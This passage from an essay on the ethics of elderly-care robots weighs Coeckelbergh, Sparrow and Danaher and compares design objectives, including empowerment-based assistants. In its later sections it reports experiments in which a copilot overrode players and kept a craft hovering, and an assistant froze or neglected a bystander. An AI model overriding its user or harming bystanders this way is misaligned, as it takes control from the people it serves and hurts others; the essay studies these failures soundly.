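Coeckelbergh (2015), in *Care robots and the future of ICT-mediated elderly care*, answers an earlier version of the dystopia that Sparrow and Linda Sparrow published in 2006. He agrees that nobody should leave old people entirely to machines, but disagrees about what technology does to social life. He points out that belonging to a community means something different today than it did in a medieval village, and now depends partly on the internet. Cutting an old person off from the internet may therefore damage her capability for affiliation, and robots could become important to affiliation in the same way.

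He also expects attitudes to change. In 2015 he wrote that people aged about 65 to 75 were already comfortable online and unlikely to oppose care robots strongly. Those people are now 76 to 86, so Ruth and Arthur belong to the generation he described. Coghlan and colleagues' interviews only partly support his view, since their participants disagreed about ElliQ.

Coeckelbergh worries about disengagement, where a technology draws people away from one another and from the things around them. A television can do this, but it can also bring a family together round a programme. The robot seal Paro has given residents something to talk about with each other.

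This reply changes what is on the list but still relies on one, since Coeckelbergh works with Nussbaum's capabilities. It also defends some robots better than others. Arthur's robot would clearly support his capability for affiliation if he used it to talk to his niece, but he uses it to avoid her. Coeckelbergh argues that a robot is partly what people make of it, and so is more than a machine when someone plays or talks with it. That may explain why the robot means a lot to Arthur, but it doesn't show that the robot cares about him, and that care is what Sparrow finds missing.

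The philosopher John Danaher attacks step 3 more directly in an essay for IEET, an institute concerned with the ethics of new technology. He argues that nobody has access to anyone else's inner life, so we can judge carers only by how they behave, and a robot that behaved just as a good carer does could fill the same role. He concedes that robots were unlikely to do this soon. Even so, he argues, many robots will add to human relationships rather than replace them.

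The argument from behaviour is too quick. Behaviour may be our only evidence that a friend cares, but most people would still be upset to learn that the friend had been acting, because they value the care that the behaviour is evidence of. A hedonist can reply that the deception would not harm them if they never found out, which returns the dispute to whether an unnoticed good can benefit anyone.

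A comparison with real care weakens Sparrow's case somewhat. Sharkey's *Robots and Human Dignity* describes a woman with Alzheimer's disease whose daughter hid a camera in her care-home room and recorded carers washing her without a word, pulling her about and slapping her. A man with dementia had 106 different carers in the year before he died. These cases aren't typical, since Sharkey also cites inspectors who found that about 90% of people received respectful and safe care. Sparrow replies that everyone regards it as a moral failing when people withhold recognition. That is true, but the person still goes without recognition. Someone who would otherwise be cared for by a hurried stranger may lose very little recognition by having a robot instead.

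Arthur chose this knowing what a robot is. He has had human visitors for eighty years and could have them again. On a hybrid account, recognition would benefit him only if he cared about it. On Sparrow's account, he loses something but also gains by living as he likes, and Sparrow gives no way to compare the two. It seems rash to conclude that Arthur is worse off overall. A well-designed robot could still allow for him changing his mind by never turning down visitors on his behalf and by keeping it easy for his niece to come back.

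### A floor with preferences above it

Designers don't have to choose one account for everything. An obvious compromise is to set a minimum standard of health and safety and follow the person's preferences above it:

if health is at or above the floor, do what she prefers; if it is below, try to raise it

Nussbaum's thresholds could be a model for the lower part. Sorell and Draper's framework resembles a version with a very low threshold, because it lets an older person risk bruises but treats serious threats to life differently.

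The result then depends almost entirely on where the floor is set. Suppose the robot measures health by the minutes Ruth spends on her feet each day. In this hypothetical, the contented Ruth manages 45 minutes, the Ruth in pain 20, the depressed Ruth 30 and the Ruth with dementia 40.

| Floor, in minutes a day | Whom the robot interrupts | Whom it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | Nobody | All four |
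| 25 | The Ruth in pain | The other three |
| 35 | The Ruth in pain and the depressed Ruth | The contented Ruth and the Ruth with dementia |
| 60 | All four | Nobody |

A floor of 35 minutes works only because the contented Ruth happens to be the most active of the four. If she preferred her chair and spent only 25 minutes a day on her feet, the robot would interrupt her every day. Any floor low enough to spare her would also miss the depressed Ruth, who manages 30.

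It would help to measure something other than activity, such as whether Ruth can get out of the chair without pain, has eaten and can call for help. The contented Ruth does well on all three, even though she sits still.

Adding more floors brings back the pestering. Suppose a designer sets ten, one for each of Nussbaum's capabilities, and the robot wrongly judges Ruth, who is content, to be below each floor on 5% of days. If the errors are independent, the robot will judge her to be below at least one floor, and so have a reason to interrupt her, on about 40% of days.

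The robot's response below the floor matters as much as the floor's height. If the robot overrides Ruth's refusals, a small measurement error has a large effect, because it obeys her "no" at 36 minutes and ignores it at 34. Such a floor should be very low. If the robot only asks a question, the contented Ruth loses a few seconds, and the designer can set the floor higher to catch more people who need help.

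### A list with a fixed weight on control

A designer could instead keep the whole list and give control extra weight. In the earlier example, Ruth scored 1 for company, 8 for enjoyment and 9 for control when the robot left her alone, and 8, 5 and 6 when it kept her talking, so talking won by 19 to 18. If control counts double, leaving her alone wins by 27 to 25.

The same weight can lead the robot to treat the depressed Ruth differently. If she scores 1, 2 and 9 alone, because she enjoys nothing, and 8, 4 and 6 with company, then company wins by 24 to 21 when control counts double, and the robot goes over. Any weight between about 1.3 and 3 produces this pair of decisions. The robot goes over to both women if the weight is lower and leaves both alone if it is higher.

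A fixed weight can therefore succeed where both the duty robot and the preference robot failed, but only if the robot reads enjoyment correctly. If it takes the contented Ruth's neutral face for misery and scores her quiet enjoyment at 2 instead of 8, the quiet afternoon's total drops to 21 and the robot interrupts her. The weight also needs revising whenever the designer adds a good to the list. If the designer adds health and scores a conversation that gets her moving 5 points higher on it, the conversation again has the higher total, 30 to 27, and control would have to count more than three times as much as the other goods for the robot to leave her alone.

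### Objectives that keep options open

A capability is valuable even if nobody uses it, which suggests an objective that rewards a robot for keeping Ruth's options open and gives it nothing extra when she takes one. Researchers have built assistants on roughly this principle using a quantity called empowerment, which measures how much a person's actions determine what happens next:

empowerment = uncertainty about the future − uncertainty that remains once one knows what the person does

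Suppose Ruth could reliably spend the next hour in her chair, in the kitchen, in the garden or at her neighbour's. Her empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct outcomes she can reliably reach, so these four give her 2 bits. If somebody locks the garden door, three remain and she has about 1.6 bits. A robot with the objective of increasing her empowerment would gain by unlocking the door, but would gain nothing more by getting her into the garden.

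In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) add this quantity, multiplied by a weight, to an assistant's ordinary reward. They use the highest value the person could reach with any pattern of actions, so her actual habits do not affect it. The assistant does not need to estimate her goals.

In a simulation to test the idea, a person stood on a grid with heavy blocks on all four sides of her, and an assistant could move the blocks. One assistant inferred her goal from her movements, as a preference-based system would. When it had only two candidate goals and one was correct, she always reached her goal, in 2.6 steps on average. When any square might be the goal, she reached it in 50% of trials. The assistant sometimes put a block on the square she wanted, and she then stood waiting beside it, which gave the assistant no further information about her goal. With the empowerment assistant, she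 reached her goal every time, but took 4.8 steps on average.

Du and colleagues then asked 20 people to play a game in which they steered a spacecraft onto a landing site with the help of a software copilot that couldn't see the site. They landed 33% of the time with empowerment in the copilot's reward, compared with 17% without it. They also felt more in control with it, although that difference could be due to chance given the number of survey questions.

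When the weight on empowerment was too high, the copilot overrode the player and kept the craft hovering, presumably because landing would have left it unable to go anywhere else. Similarly, settling down for the afternoon closes off Ruth's other ways of spending it, so a robot that put too much weight on her options would have a reason to stop her from settling.

A later version of the measure creates a more serious problem for people who rest. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) uses "effective empowerment", which depends on what a person actually does rather than the most they could do. This is easier to estimate, and the method did well in a cooperative cooking game. Suppose, however, that Ruth can either stay in or go into the garden each afternoon. Her effective empowerment is 1 bit if she goes out on half of all afternoons, 0.47 bits if she goes out on one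 in ten, and 0 if she never goes out, even though she is always free to. An assistant that could change her habits would therefore score higher by making them less predictable.

The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, more effective empowerment raises the guaranteed minimum of how much people get, on average, of what they want. One assumption is that their goals are spread evenly over all possible outcomes. That may be reasonable when the assistant knows nothing about its user, but it fits poorly for a woman who has wanted the same chair and the same programme for years.

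The original measure suits the four Ruths better, though not equally well. A robot using it would leave the contented Ruth alone. If the measure included pain, the robot would have a reason to get the sore hip treated, because the hip keeps that Ruth from reaching the garden. The robot would also have a reason to leave shoes by the door for the Ruth with dementia. But the depressed Ruth can physically go anywhere she likes, so her score would be perfect and the robot would abandon her, much as the preference robot does.

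Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, trained a coding assistant to complete only the text that a language model can easily predict and to stop where the programmer has a real decision to make. In a study with 18 programmers, 78% preferred it to a strong conventional assistant. It made 38% fewer suggestions, and the programmers accepted a larger share of them.

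A care robot that stopped when the user had a decision to make would be welcome, but the other half of the principle, automating whatever is predictable, transfers badly to care. Writing predictable code is usually a chore. Ruth's most predictable habit is getting up at two o'clock and switching on the radio, and she might not want a robot to do that for her.

The experiments with game players and programmers compared assistants with different objectives, but neither was about care. The oldest player was 49, and all the participants had a task to finish. Neither experiment compared an assistant that follows a list of goods with one that follows a person's preferences. A study that did so could give the same residents each kind of robot for a few weeks, then count each robot's needless interruptions and missed problems.

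### Other people in the room

Protecting one person's options can reduce somebody else's. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated an assistant that serves one user on a small grid while a bystander pursues her own goals. They counted how often the bystander had less effective empowerment than she would have had with an assistant that acted at random. Each figure in the table comes from 100 randomly generated layouts.

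| What the assistant can do | It maximises the user's empowerment | It infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistant that inferred goals harmed the bystander in nearly every layout when it could freeze her. Yang and colleagues suggest that it treated her movements as noise that interfered with the user's goal. The empowerment assistant had less reason to freeze her, because its calculations assumed that she would move at random. It could still harm her by neglect. In one layout she started trapped in a corner, and the assistant left her there because freeing her did not help the user.

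The researchers also tried an objective that summed the two people's empowerment with equal weight. Among 106 layouts in which the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the joint objective increased her empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user achieved less as a result, and the mathematics doesn't determine how much each person should count. In a care home, a robot that moves a tea trolley out of Ruth's way may leave it in front of her neighbour's door. If Ruth is the robot's only user, somebody has to decide whether it should go back for the trolley.
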